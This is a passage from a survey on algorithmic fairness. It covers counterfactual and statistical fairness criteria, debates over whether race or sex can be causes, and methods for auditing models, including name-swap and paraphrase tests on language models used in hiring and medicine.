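- **Disease:** Each group has 200 sick people and 800 healthy people. The feature is a marker found in 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people. The hospital tests every sick person, but only 400 healthy people in group 0 and 100 in group 1.
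- **Lending:** The feature is a good financial record. Of those with good records, 90% repay, compared with 50% of the others. The bank's customers have 400 good and 100 poor records in group 0, and 200 good and 300 poor records in group 1.

| Group 0 / group 1 | Crime | Disease | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions | **40% / 40%** | 37% / 63% | 80% / 40% |
| True positive rate | 77% / 77% | **90% / 90%** | 88% / 55% |
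| False positive rate | 36% / 30% | **10% / 10%** | 44% / 12% |
| Positive predictive value | 20% / 40% | 82% / 95% | **90% / 90%** |

All three models are counterfactually fair, but each satisfies only the statistical criterion that matches its setting. An auditor who applied equalized odds to the crime model would wrongly conclude that it was counterfactually unfair.

These results depend on three assumptions. Anthis and Veitch call the first a "purely spurious" association, meaning that once we know someone's group, only the features that group membership does not affect give further information about the label. This excludes cases in which race affects the quality of a student's schooling and schooling affects the grades that the model predicts. The other two assumptions are that nothing confounds the protected attribute with the other variables and that no causal effects cancel out exactly.

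Inferring counterfactual fairness from a statistical criterion requires the last assumption. Silva's standardised score satisfies parity because the effects of group membership do cancel out. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence in a model that nobody has adjusted for fairness, but a developer may create it by adjusting a model until it satisfies parity. Anthis and Veitch suggest using methods that enforce statistical criteria to achieve counterfactual fairness, but the assumption is hardest to defend for models adjusted in this way.

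The match between counterfactual fairness and calibration can also fail when a model makes yes-or-no predictions. The proof compares people who match on the features that the protected attribute doesn't affect, but a yes-or-no model can give the same prediction to people who differ on those features. A counterfactually fair model can then have unequal predictive values across groups. The match holds for a score that keeps all the information about the label in those features.

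An auditor must also know which setting applies. If the authorities record crimes unevenly and the data include only people selected partly by their features and race, none of the three criteria matches the causal definition. The COMPAS data could have both problems, because the label is arrest and everyone in the data had already been arrested.

### Parity at each level of ability

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, prove an equivalence for a looser kind of counterfactual. In their example, a student's coursework depends on hidden ability (V), gender and chance events, such as a distracting neighbour. Ability is independent of gender. To find a student's counterfactual prediction, they infer the student's ability, switch the gender, and randomly draw new coursework from the range produced by students of that ability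 and the new gender. This keeps the student's ability fixed but lets the chance events differ.

The new coursework has the same distribution as that of real students with the same ability and the other gender. Counterfactual fairness therefore becomes a comparison between two groups of real students. It holds if and only if, for every ability level v,

Ŷ ⊥ A | V = v

The model must satisfy demographic parity within each level of ability. Since ability has the same distribution in both groups, this implies overall demographic parity, but a model can satisfy parity overall without satisfying it at each level. In a simulation by Generali Lince and colleagues, a feature rises with the hidden trait in one group and falls with it in the other. A model can achieve overall parity there by treating people with high values of the feature alike, even though they have the most of the trait in one group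 and the least in the other.

The proof requires that coursework and gender together reveal ability exactly. Otherwise, students with the same coursework and gender could have high or low ability, and their counterfactual predictions would be a mixture of the predictions for the two levels. A model could then favour one gender at the high level and the other at the low level, and still be counterfactually fair if the mixtures matched. An auditor also could not sort students by ability to check for parity.

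The equivalence is consistent with Silva. The correlation ρ matters because it connects two versions of the same person, and drawing new luck removes any connection between them beyond ability. This makes the criterion testable once ability is known, but the criterion no longer determines whether a particular student with the same luck would have received the same prediction. Generali Lince and colleagues, who use the equivalence to build a method for adjusting trained models, warn that bias may persist if the estimate of ability is poor or still reflects the protected attribute.

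### A scale from demographic to predictive parity

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) connects these two criteria, which usually conflict. The user decides which of the direct, indirect and spurious routes from the protected attribute to the prediction to allow, for example because of business necessity. The attribute must have no effect on the prediction along a forbidden route, and its effect on the prediction along an allowed route must equal its effect on the actual outcome. Earlier path-specific criteria did not restrict allowed routes, so a model could exaggerate a real difference between groups and still pass.

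If the user forbids every route, all three effects must be zero, which gives demographic parity. If the user allows every route, the prediction should reflect every difference between groups in the actual outcome, which Plečko and Bareinboim identify with predictive parity. Allowing only some routes gives a criterion between the two.

They applied this test to COMPAS. In the table, positive numbers mean higher rates for non-white defendants, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

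| Route | Effect on actual re-offending | Effect on COMPAS prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 6.0 ± 3.0 |
| Indirect, through criminal history and charge | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 7.7 ± 1.5 |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3.2 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.6 |

If a court allowed only the racial differences due to age and sex, COMPAS would fail on the direct and indirect effects of race, which should then be zero. It would pass on the spurious effect, which does not differ significantly between the prediction and re-offending. Even if the court allowed all three effects, COMPAS would fail on the direct effect, because race directly affects the prediction but not re-offending. COMPAS does not ask about race, so this direct effect presumably comes from other questionnaire answers that the analysis left out.

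The scale helps with choosing a criterion, but a model still cannot satisfy both demographic and predictive parity when base rates differ, except in degenerate cases. The links at the ends of the scale are also weaker than the word "reconciling" suggests. For example, the model in the second invented admission table satisfies demographic parity although its direct and indirect effects are not zero.

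Suppose group membership directly causes an outcome to occur at a rate of 60% in one group and 30% in the other, and a model makes positive predictions at random at those same rates. Group membership then has the same effect on the predictions as on the outcome, but positive predictions are correct 60% of the time in the first group and 30% in the second. Matching effects therefore do not guarantee predictive parity unless the model also predicts well. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that a score equal to the true probability of the outcome, given all the recorded variables, satisfies predictive parity.

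### Outcomes under each decision

Another group of definitions uses counterfactuals about the decision instead of the protected attribute. They address the problem that recorded outcomes often depend on how someone responded to a risk. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that predicts which students will fail an exam without tutoring. Everyone who receives tutoring passes, but only boys attend because the sessions clash with girls' sports practice.

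Suppose 40 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls would fail without help, and the model flags exactly those students. Tutors help 20 of the flagged boys, who pass. The records now show that 80 boys passed, 20 of whom the model had flagged, so the false positive rate for boys is 25%. For girls it is zero. The model appears unfair to boys, although it made no mistakes about who needed help.

Coston and colleagues therefore replace the recorded outcome with Y⁰, the outcome a person would have had without the intervention. Counterfactual equalized odds requires

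Ŷ ⊥ A | Y⁰

The model of exam failure satisfies this. Coston and colleagues prove that a model with ordinary equalized odds also has counterfactual equalized odds only if a balance condition holds. That condition is unlikely to hold when decision-makers intervene more often for one group than for another at the same level of risk. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) also adopts the counterfactual definition and studies how to meet it through post-processing.

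They also explain why they do not use counterfactuals about the protected attribute. A girl might be at high risk of failing because her parents or teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. Predicting how she would have done as a boy could deny her the tutor she needs.

Records show Y⁰ only for people who did not receive the intervention. Estimating it for everyone else requires that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, that everyone had some chance of receiving no intervention, and that the data include everything that influenced both the decision and Y⁰. The last assumption is untestable. Let T be 1 for people who received the intervention, π(X) the estimated chance of receiving it, and s₀(X) the estimated chance that Y⁰ is 1. The average of Y⁰ is then the average over everyone of

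s₀(X) + (1 − T)/(1 − π(X)) × (Y − s₀(X))

The second term corrects the first using errors among untreated people, giving more weight to those who resemble treated people. The estimate is reliable in large samples if either π or s₀ is correct.

Coston and colleagues applied this method to more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The intervention was an investigation, and the outcome was another referral within six months. A model that predicted the risk of another referral if no investigation took place seemed poorly calibrated by race when compared with recorded outcomes, but it was well calibrated when compared with the estimates of Y⁰. The difference arose because Black families' cases were more likely to be investigated, which reduced their risk of another referral.

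Since nobody can observe the true Y⁰ for investigated families, Coston and colleagues also compared the predictions with social workers' later decisions. When each model flagged half of all calls, their model flagged 73% of the cases in which a child was later placed outside the home, while a model trained on recorded outcomes flagged only slightly more than half of them. This supports the method if the social workers were good judges of risk.

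Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that Y⁰ alone is not enough, because a fair decision should also depend on what the intervention would achieve. Let D be the decision, Y(1) the outcome with the intervention and Y(0) the outcome without it. Principal fairness requires

D ⊥ A | Y(1), Y(0)

In their example, a judge decides whether to detain or release people who are awaiting trial. There are four types of people, depending on whether they would commit a new crime under each decision:

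| Type | Crime if detained | Crime if released | People in group 1 | People in group 2 | Detained in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 150 | 100 | 80% |
| Preventable | No | Yes | 140 | 160 | 50% |
| Backlash | Yes | No | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Safe | No | No | 150 | 200 | 20% |

The judge detains each type at the same rate in both groups, so the decisions satisfy principal fairness. But they fail demographic parity, because the judge detains 50% of group 1 and 44% of group 2. They also fail equalized odds, because among people who commit a new crime, the judge had detained 60% of group 1 and 50% of group 2. They fail counterfactual equalized odds as well. Among people who would commit a crime if released, the judge detains 66% of group 1 and 62% of group 2, because more of those in group 1 are the dangerous type and fewer are the preventable type.

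If detention made new crimes impossible, principal fairness and counterfactual equalized odds would be the same, but Imai and Jiang found that people sometimes commit crimes after a judge decides to detain them. They add that the effect of the decision also varies from person to person in lending and university admissions.

Nobody can observe which type a person is, so principal fairness needs assumptions as well. One is that detention never makes a crime more likely, which rules out the backlash type. Anyone who is released and commits no crime must then be safe, so an auditor who estimates the number of safe people in each group can calculate how often the judge releases them. That estimate requires data on everything that influenced both the judge's decisions and the outcomes. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) uses an experiment to study whether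 showing judges a risk score reduces group differences within each type.

If every type is equally common in each group and detention never makes a crime more likely, principal fairness is equivalent to satisfying demographic parity, equalized odds and equal predictive values together. Imai and Jiang expect the first condition to fail often, because discrimination can affect people's circumstances and therefore how they would behave.

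Even when types are equally common, principal fairness neither implies counterfactual fairness nor follows from it. A judge whose decisions depend directly on race can satisfy principal fairness if the detention rates for each type match across races. The criterion also takes people's types as given, so if past discrimination has made members of one group more likely to offend when released, it allows the judge to detain more of them. But it doesn't require working out what an arrestee would have been like as a member of another race.

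## Whether race or sex can be treated as a cause

Every causal definition discussed so far assumes that an analyst can change the protected attribute, at least hypothetically, and trace the effects through a graph. Some statisticians, philosophers and legal scholars think this assumption rests on a mistaken view of what race and sex are. If they are right, the score an applicant would have had in the other group does not exist, so it cannot be estimated.

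### No causation without manipulation

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland defended a condition on causal claims with the maxim "no causation without manipulation". The argument that race fails this condition has three premises:

1. The effect of a treatment on a person is the difference between that person's outcome with the treatment and the same person's outcome without it.
2. This comparison makes sense only if the same person could have been in either condition.
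3. Nobody could have been of another race and still been the same person.

It follows that race has no effect on anyone, and a claim of such an effect describes only an association. *Causes* quotes Holland's 2003 version, in which causes are "experiences that units undergo and not attributes that they possess".

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, describes a related problem of timing. An experimenter gives a treatment at a definite moment, without changing the past. If race is a treatment, people receive it at birth, so their schooling, income and manner of speaking come later and may be among its effects. Changing an adult's race would therefore require a different past. Kohler-Hausmann compares this to asking how Hillary Clinton's inauguration in January 2017 would have changed ridership on the Washington metro, which would require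 us to imagine a different election too.

The economist James Heckman replied that Holland had confused defining an effect with estimating it. On this view, the second premise requires only that we can describe the alternative, not that anyone can bring it about. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, repeat the philosopher Naftali Weinberger's example of smoking. Researchers may not order people to smoke, but they can estimate the effects of smoking by comparing similar people who do and do not smoke. The example shows that a practicable experiment is not required, but it is a weaker objection to the third premise. We have a fair idea of what a smoker would have been like without cigarettes, but much less idea of which features of a person would stay the same if their race were different.

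Silva reports a more hostile reply, that many of the statisticians who deny that race and sex are causes have worked for the Educational Testing Service. That organisation has an interest in saying that neither can cause anyone's test score, and it published Holland's 2003 paper. This is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not show that any premise is false.

Race partly meets Holland's condition when it is an input to a trained model, because an attribute-swap test can change the entry for race and run the same model on both versions of the record. But the test cannot show what the record would have contained if the person had lived their whole life as a different race, which counterfactual fairness requires.

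### Perceived race

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, accept Holland's condition but define the treatment as a decision maker's perception of a person's race. They study the decision maker instead of the person being judged. An experimenter can vary this perception, for example by changing the name on a job application. In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner says the natural moment to start the treatment is when the decision maker first perceives the trait. An analyst may hold fixed only what came before that moment.

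A lawsuit over policing in Alamance County, North Carolina, shows why the timing matters. An expert for the federal government analysed 20,059 forms that sheriff's deputies filled in after traffic stops, to see whether Latino drivers fared worse. In 2015 the judge found the analysis inadequate, partly because it did not adjust for how drivers behaved towards the deputies. Kohler-Hausmann points out that this adjustment would be a mistake under Greiner and Rubin's approach, because a deputy who has already seen the driver may act in a way that provokes a reaction, or may record a "furtive" movement to justify a search.

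The approach also assumes that the decision maker's perception of race is one definite thing and that how it arose does not matter. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, object that perceiving someone's race is often bound up with perceiving their other relevant features. An employer who reads "high school diploma" may picture a worse school if the applicant is Black than if the applicant is white. In that case, an experimenter who changes the applicant's apparent race also changes the apparent qualification.

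Even where its assumptions hold, the perception reading leaves out the effects of race earlier in life. Greiner and Rubin say that much depends on being willing to "exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". That may be reasonable for a lender who had no part in an applicant's schooling. It works badly for a police department deciding which neighbourhoods to patrol, because its commanders have always known who lives there, so there is no time before they perceived the residents' race. The reading supports a causal interpretation of the direct effect of perceived race in the earlier decomposition, but not of the indirect effects through schooling or arrests.

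### Whether department choice is part of what sex is

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the causal diagram itself. Each arrow in such a diagram stands for a separate mechanism, which an analyst can change without changing the others. Causal modellers call this modularity. In the Berkeley example, one equation gives department choice as a function of sex, and another gives admission as a function of sex and department. Modularity allows an analyst to separate the direct effect of sex from the indirect one by changing sex in one equation but not the other.

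Their next premise is that modularity fails when one variable partly constitutes another. A thrown rock causes a window to break, and the rock and the window exist independently of each other. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule rather than cause it. Removing one hydrogen atom leaves a hydroxide ion, not a water molecule with one input changed.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion as an example. A causal diagram with an arrow from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass implies that every Catholic could attend a synagogue on Saturdays instead, without changing what Catholicism means or any of its other effects. That seems wrong, because Sunday Mass is part of what Catholicism is.

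They then argue that sex resembles Catholicism in this respect. If sex were only a bodily trait, like attached earlobes, an admissions officer who rejected people because of it would be acting irrationally and unkindly, but nobody would think the law needed a special category for this wrong. Sex discrimination is a special wrong because sex shapes how people are brought up, which careers others think suitable for them and which subjects they study. If earlobes came to shape people's lives in the same way, earlobe discrimination would become a serious matter too.

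Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that drawing a causal arrow from sex to department choice is a mistake, because department choice is part of what makes up the social category of sex rather than an effect of it. On their view, if we ask how Berkeley would treat women if women and men applied to mathematics at equal rates, we are asking about a society where sex means something different, and the answer would not necessarily tell us whether Berkeley discriminates in our own.

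Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose replacing causal diagrams with constitutive diagrams, which would map the practices, beliefs and social patterns that make a category what it is. A diagram for sex might include the facts that more men than women apply to study mathematics and that admissions officers associate the subject with men. People could use it to ask how the meaning of sex would change if one of these facts changed, and to debate which decisions are fair given what sex now means. The proposal doesn't give an auditor a quantity to calculate, and it leaves open how to tell whether a feature is constitutive. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also accept that the debate needs a moral theory.

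### Bundles, signals and individual changes

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves draw a distinction that weakens the objection, between changing a fact about one person and changing a social category. Their example is Clara, a Catholic who has not been to Mass since she was six. Her absence does not change Catholicism. Similarly, changing the department on one application does not change the social meaning of sex, so the objection is strongest against counterfactuals about a whole society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that comparisons between individuals interest us only for what they reveal about the category in general. A sociologist might agree, but an auditor who wants to know whether a model would have scored one applicant differently does not have to.

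In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) accept that race is complex and propose studying one element of it at a time, such as a name, a dialect or a neighbourhood. Kohler-Hausmann objects that this assumes race as a whole keeps the same causal properties when one of its elements changes. Mossé and colleagues think the problem is real for sweeping changes, such as a policy that alters where people live, but often negligible in a small experiment.

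Weinberger (2022) treats names and similar features as signals of race rather than parts of it. An experimenter can then vary the signal without changing race, and a single causal diagram can contain both. Mossé and colleagues reply that the method works only if every troublesome feature is a signal, including a person's university, wealth and social position. Race would then be little more than appearance and ancestry, a view that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject. Weinberger's proposal therefore suits people who already hold a narrow view of race but gives others no reason to adopt it.

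Silva dismisses this kind of objection in a footnote as an "old favorite zombie". According to Silva, critics argue that because race is complex and no single intervention obviously controls all its aspects, no aspect of race can be a cause. That conclusion would not follow, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann rely on modularity, which Silva does not discuss.

### Race at two levels of description

Mossé and colleagues accept that race may be partly made up of social facts, but still treat it as a cause. They start with a bird trained to peck at anything red. It pecks at a crimson object because the object is crimson, and also because the object is red. Changing the object from red to blue necessarily changes its shade, so a single modular diagram cannot include both variables. The variables can instead go in two diagrams, a detailed one with shades and a simpler one with colours, connected by a rule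 that assigns each shade to a colour.

The simpler diagram is legitimate if it implies the same effects as the detailed one. Changing crimson to cyan, or scarlet to turquoise, must have the same effect on the bird as changing red to blue. Mossé and colleagues call this causal consistency. A looser version requires the average effect of the detailed changes to be very close to almost all of the individual effects.

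In this account, race corresponds to colour, and features such as appearance, ancestry, name, education and work history correspond to its shades. Race causes an outcome if changing a person's race by changing some of these features also changes the outcome. Modularity has to hold within each diagram but not between diagrams.

This answers the claim that a causal model must separate race from everything that makes it up, but it does not determine which features belong on the list. Race also may not have a single effect, because changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, may not affect an employer in the same way as changing "Greg" to "Jamal". Mossé and colleagues regard it as largely an empirical question whether the effects are similar enough for race to be useful as a cause.

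### What makes unequal treatment discrimination

Kohler-Hausmann's 2019 argument would still matter if race were a simple cause, because an action can depend counterfactually on a trait without being discriminatory. If a police officer who hates freckles arrests someone he would otherwise have let go, the arrest depends on the freckles and is wrong, but it is not the kind of wrong that anti-discrimination law exists to prevent. Race differs from freckles because of slavery, segregation and the meanings that people still attach to skin colour. "Discrimination" is a "thick" ethical concept (the philosopher Bernard Williams's term), meaning that it both describes an action and judges it. For Kohler-Hausmann, an action is discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way.

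The freckles example shows that a counterfactual difference is not sufficient for discrimination. Defenders of causal definitions can accept this. Mossé and colleagues say that someone suffers direct racial discrimination *only if* race caused worse treatment, and Kusner and colleagues leave the choice of protected attributes to the user.

Kohler-Hausmann's more damaging point is that the comparison looks purely factual but depends on a moral judgment about what to hold fixed. In some American drug cases, undercover agents invite people to rob a store of drugs that does not exist. None of the 95 defendants in 18 such cases in the Southern District of New York was white. In 2015 a judge refused to order the government to disclose how it had chosen its targets, partly because the defendants had not identified a similar white person whom the agents had passed over. Kohler-Hausmann, who submitted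 an expert report in the case, argues that nobody can decide which similarities matter without a view about what fair targeting would be.

A 2019 essay in Phenomenal World discusses whether path-specific effects could meet this challenge, since they can count some of the effects of past inequality. The user must still decide which paths are fair, and the method begins by changing the value of race at the top of a causal diagram.

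Critics also say that discrimination calls for a constitutive rather than a causal explanation. Mossé and colleagues reply that a constitutive explanation can be causal. Suppose Oona's parents forbid her to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. We can ask whether they would have let her watch it if she had been an adult, or whether they would have let her if childhood came with different rules. Applied to race, the first question is about a person's membership in a category, and the second is about the norms that make up the category. Both questions are causal, but an auditor can't answer either one just by querying a model, and the second requires imagining a different society.

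### One defendant and several white counterparts

According to Phenomenal World, Judea Pearl supported his causal account of discrimination with a court's test for employment cases. Under that test, a court considers what the employer would have done if the employee had been of another race and "everything else had been the same". Several different people can fit that description. In *Bostock*, an employer had dismissed a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, while the dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have dismissed.

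The same difficulty arises with a risk tool. Suppose a tool that does not use race gives one point for each prior arrest, one for having no job and one for unstable housing, and labels anyone with four or more points high-risk. A hypothetical Black defendant has three prior arrests, no job and unstable housing. The figures for his possible white counterparts are based on the assumption that police watch white people less closely and that white people find work and housing more easily.

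| Person | Prior arrests | Points for work and housing | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Black defendant | 3 | 2 | 5 | High-risk |
| A white man with the same record | 3 | 2 | 5 | High-risk |
| A white man with the same conduct, job and housing | 1 | 2 | 3 | Low-risk |
| The man the defendant would have been if raised as white | 1 | 0 | 1 | Low-risk |

Under Holland's condition, the last row describes a different person, so it cannot show an effect of race on the defendant. Greiner and Rubin would first ask whose decision is being studied. If it is the tool's, the defendant is compared with the man who has the same record, and the effect of race is zero. If it is that of the officers who made the earlier arrests, the defendant is compared with the man whose conduct was the same. Counterfactual fairness uses the last row, provided the defendant's background factors stay fixed.

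Even the man with the same record may not be equivalent to the defendant. If police miss more of white men's offences, a white man with three arrests has probably committed more offences than a defendant of another race with three arrests. Mossé and colleagues warn that a comparison may pair a typical member of one group with a very unusual member of another. They add that the unusual person can still be the right comparison if there is a good moral reason to treat the two people alike. For example, a court might think that people with equal records deserve equal scores, however unusual the record is for one group.

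The constitutive objection also applies to the man with the same record. If closer policing and worse access to jobs are part of what it means to be Black in the United States, he differs from the defendant in only some of the features that make up race. The three counterparts score 0, 2 and 4 points lower than the defendant. Two of these differences are far from the average of 2 points, so the tool fails even the looser version of causal consistency, and "the effect of race on the score" has no single value. If the differences had been 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 points, the choice of counterpart would hardly have mattered.

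None of the rows shows that the tool is unfair. People who think the state should not punish someone for being watched more closely will object to the 2-point difference, while people who regard any arrest record as a fair basis for a score will not. Kohler-Hausmann is right that this dispute is moral, but that does not make the causal claims meaningless. An auditor who reports that race adds 2 points should still say which features changed and which stayed the same.

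### What statistical criteria still assume about groups

An auditor can compare false positive rates without saying what would have happened to a Black defendant if he or she were white. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. Holland's condition therefore does not apply to this finding, which would stand even if race could not cause anything.

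Group criteria still require a choice about which white defendants are the right comparison for Black defendants. Some criteria use all white defendants, while others use only those with the same outcome or the same score. As Carey and Wu point out, the results also describe only group averages, so equal rates do not guarantee fair treatment of an individual or a smaller subgroup.

Statistical criteria also need a column that records each person's group. In the Alamance County case, another government expert had two observers sit in parked cars and note which traffic violators looked Hispanic. The judge excluded the study, partly because the observers had no stated standard for deciding who looked Hispanic. Kohler-Hausmann also cites 2012 research by Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner, who found that how others classify a person's race can change over time. Observers tended to reclassify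 successful people as white and unsuccessful people as Black.

Such reclassification can by itself create a gap in false positive rates. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants who are not arrested again, clerks would always record 400 as Black and 400 as white, but could record the other 200 either way. A tool wrongly flags 30% of each of these three sets. If the clerks toss a coin for the uncertain cases, the expected false positive rate is about 30% for both races. If they instead record the 60 flagged people among the uncertain cases as Black and the 140 unflagged people as white, the same flags give rates of 39% for Black defendants (180 of 460) and 22% for white defendants (120 of 540).

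Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises fairness metrics for treating people as isolated data points, when networks and rankings connect their outcomes. Ferrara also objects to reporting a gap between groups as a single number. Dividing people by race, sex and age at once can leave groups so small that chance produces large gaps, so Ferrara proposes statistical tests that account for group size. These tests can show whether a gap is larger than chance would explain, but their results still depend on how people were assigned to groups.

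## Auditing a trained model with real cases and with edited inputs

A statistical audit looks for bias in a trained model by running it on real cases and comparing the results across groups. An attribute-swap test instead edits a case so that it seems to come from a member of another group, then compares the two outputs. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used both methods on the same people in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They obtained 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district and asked language models to rate each applicant from 1 to 5.

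The statistical audit of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was hard to interpret. When only a rating of 5 counted as a pass, women passed more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants, but these estimates were imprecise. The racial gap reversed with a pass mark of 4 and nearly disappeared with a pass mark of 3. Even a precise estimate would not have shown whether the model favoured a group or whether that group's applicants were better qualified.

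For the swap test, Gaebler and colleagues changed the name, pronouns and similar clues in each application to make eight versions, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial groups. Eight models from 2023 and 2024 generally rated the female versions moderately higher than the male ones, and the Asian, Black and Hispanic versions moderately higher than the white ones. All versions of an application described the same qualifications, so qualifications could not explain these differences in ratings.

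### Sample size in a statistical audit

A statistical audit needs a sample that represents the people the model will score and a record of each person's group. Every fairness criterion except demographic parity also requires labels. Employers seldom have labels for the applicants they rejected, because they never saw those applicants do the job.

The sample also has to be large. If a model selects a share p₁ of n₁ people in one group and p₀ of n₀ people in another, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is approximately

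(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀)

In repeated samples, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap. Suppose a model selects 100 of 400 men and 80 of 400 women. The gap is 5 percentage points, with an interval from −0.8 to 10.8 points. The impact ratio is 0.80, low enough to raise concern under the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in United States employment law. Its interval runs from 0.62 to 1.04, so the data are compatible with both a severe disparity and no disparity. Narrowing the gap's margin of error to one percentage point would take about 13,350 people in each group.

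Estimating error rates requires a larger sample because each rate is calculated from only some of the people in a group. If 80 of the 400 people in each group have a positive label and the model identifies about 70% of those 80, the margin of error for the difference in true positive rates is 14 percentage points.

Checking whether the two groups' separate intervals overlap is an unreliable way to tell whether their selection rates differ. Wang (2026), in *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning*, calls this a "trap". With 600 people in each group and the same selection rates as before, the separate intervals overlap, but the interval for the gap runs from 0.3 to 9.7 points and excludes zero.

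A very large sample makes estimates of disparities precise but does not explain them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) describes an audit of about 497,000 records from a public employment service whose selection process had seven stages, some automated. The audit found parity overall, but disparities by salary and age and for people in particular combinations of groups. Because the records lacked qualifications and later outcomes, the auditor could not tell whether the software, the staff or the data had caused the disparities.

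When queries are expensive, an auditor can save money by choosing cases well. *Audit Me If You Can* presents a method called BAFA, which estimates the difference between groups in AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The auditor queries the model on a small sample and trains two substitute models that closely reproduce the scores seen so far, one with the largest possible gap between groups and the other with the smallest. The auditor then queries the real model on the cases where the substitutes disagree most, and repeats the process until the two gaps are nearly equal.

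BAFA needed 144 queries to bring its average error down to 0.02 on a hate-speech classifier, compared with 5,956 for ordinary stratified sampling. The researchers had deliberately built a large gap of about 0.14 into that classifier. The saving was smaller for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which inferred people's professions from their biographies. There, BAFA needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. The true gap was between 0.02 and 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could hide much or all of it. BAFA also doesn't reduce the need for data, since in both cases the auditor started with about 50,000 texts that already had labels and group membership.

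### From changed names to edited inputs

Swap tests come from experiments on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation.

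A model can process the same résumé under two names independently, whereas an employer would notice the duplicate. This makes the comparison much more precise. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name and asked whether to call each candidate. The answers matched in 22,628 pairs. The model chose only the candidate with the white name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, with an interval from 1.82 to 2.43. If the model had accepted about half of all candidates, two separate samples of 24,024 people each would have given a margin of error about three times as wide.

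A swap test measures how the model responds to a particular edit, but not how group membership shaped the rest of the input, so Gaebler and colleagues call it a conservative measure of disparate impact. A hiring model that deleted every name and pronoun before rating applicants would pass a test that swapped them, even if it favoured colleges or hobbies more common in one group.

Swap tests also work on tabular data. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) replaces each candidate's protected attributes and listed proxies with the values of the favoured group and runs the model again. This takes two queries per decision and identifies which decisions change as a result. Barach acknowledges that the test misses unlisted proxies.

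### Comparing a swap with a paraphrase

Editing a text to change an attribute such as gender also changes its wording, and language models can react to any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions about patients. The model changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% when they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, and the two rates are statistically indistinguishable. Without the paraphrase test, the first rate would seem to suggest that gender affects about one diagnosis in seven.

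Yang and colleagues describe such an edit as a compound treatment, because it combines the attribute with a particular way of expressing it. Changing the pronouns and adding "the patient is female" both change the stated gender, but they may affect a model's output differently, in which case there is no single effect of gender on the output.

They recommend comparing the edit with a matched paraphrase:

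1. Make the edit and calculate what share of the tokens (words or parts of words) it changes.
2. Use another language model to paraphrase the original, changing about the same share of tokens while keeping the meaning.
3. Run the audited model on the original, the edited version and the paraphrase.
4. Test whether the edit changes the output more than the paraphrase does.

Matching the share of tokens changed is important. In one small model, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers to a question about whether patients could manage at home, while paraphrases that altered 60% changed 14%.

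Yang and colleagues used this method to re-analyse MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions that earlier researchers had used to argue that models were sensitive to gender and writing style. Two Llama models answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient. The four edits were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding expressive language. With five measures of change, there were 120 tests, and only 5 were significant after correction for multiple testing. All 5 involved expressive language and the smaller model, and none involved gender.

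Repeated runs of the same prompt would not have been a sufficient baseline. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed effects larger than the random variation between such runs, but 12 of those 14 did not stand out when compared with paraphrases.

Two checks suggest that the method is neither too strict nor too lenient. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. Making the patient a year older should not affect that answer. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was borderline.

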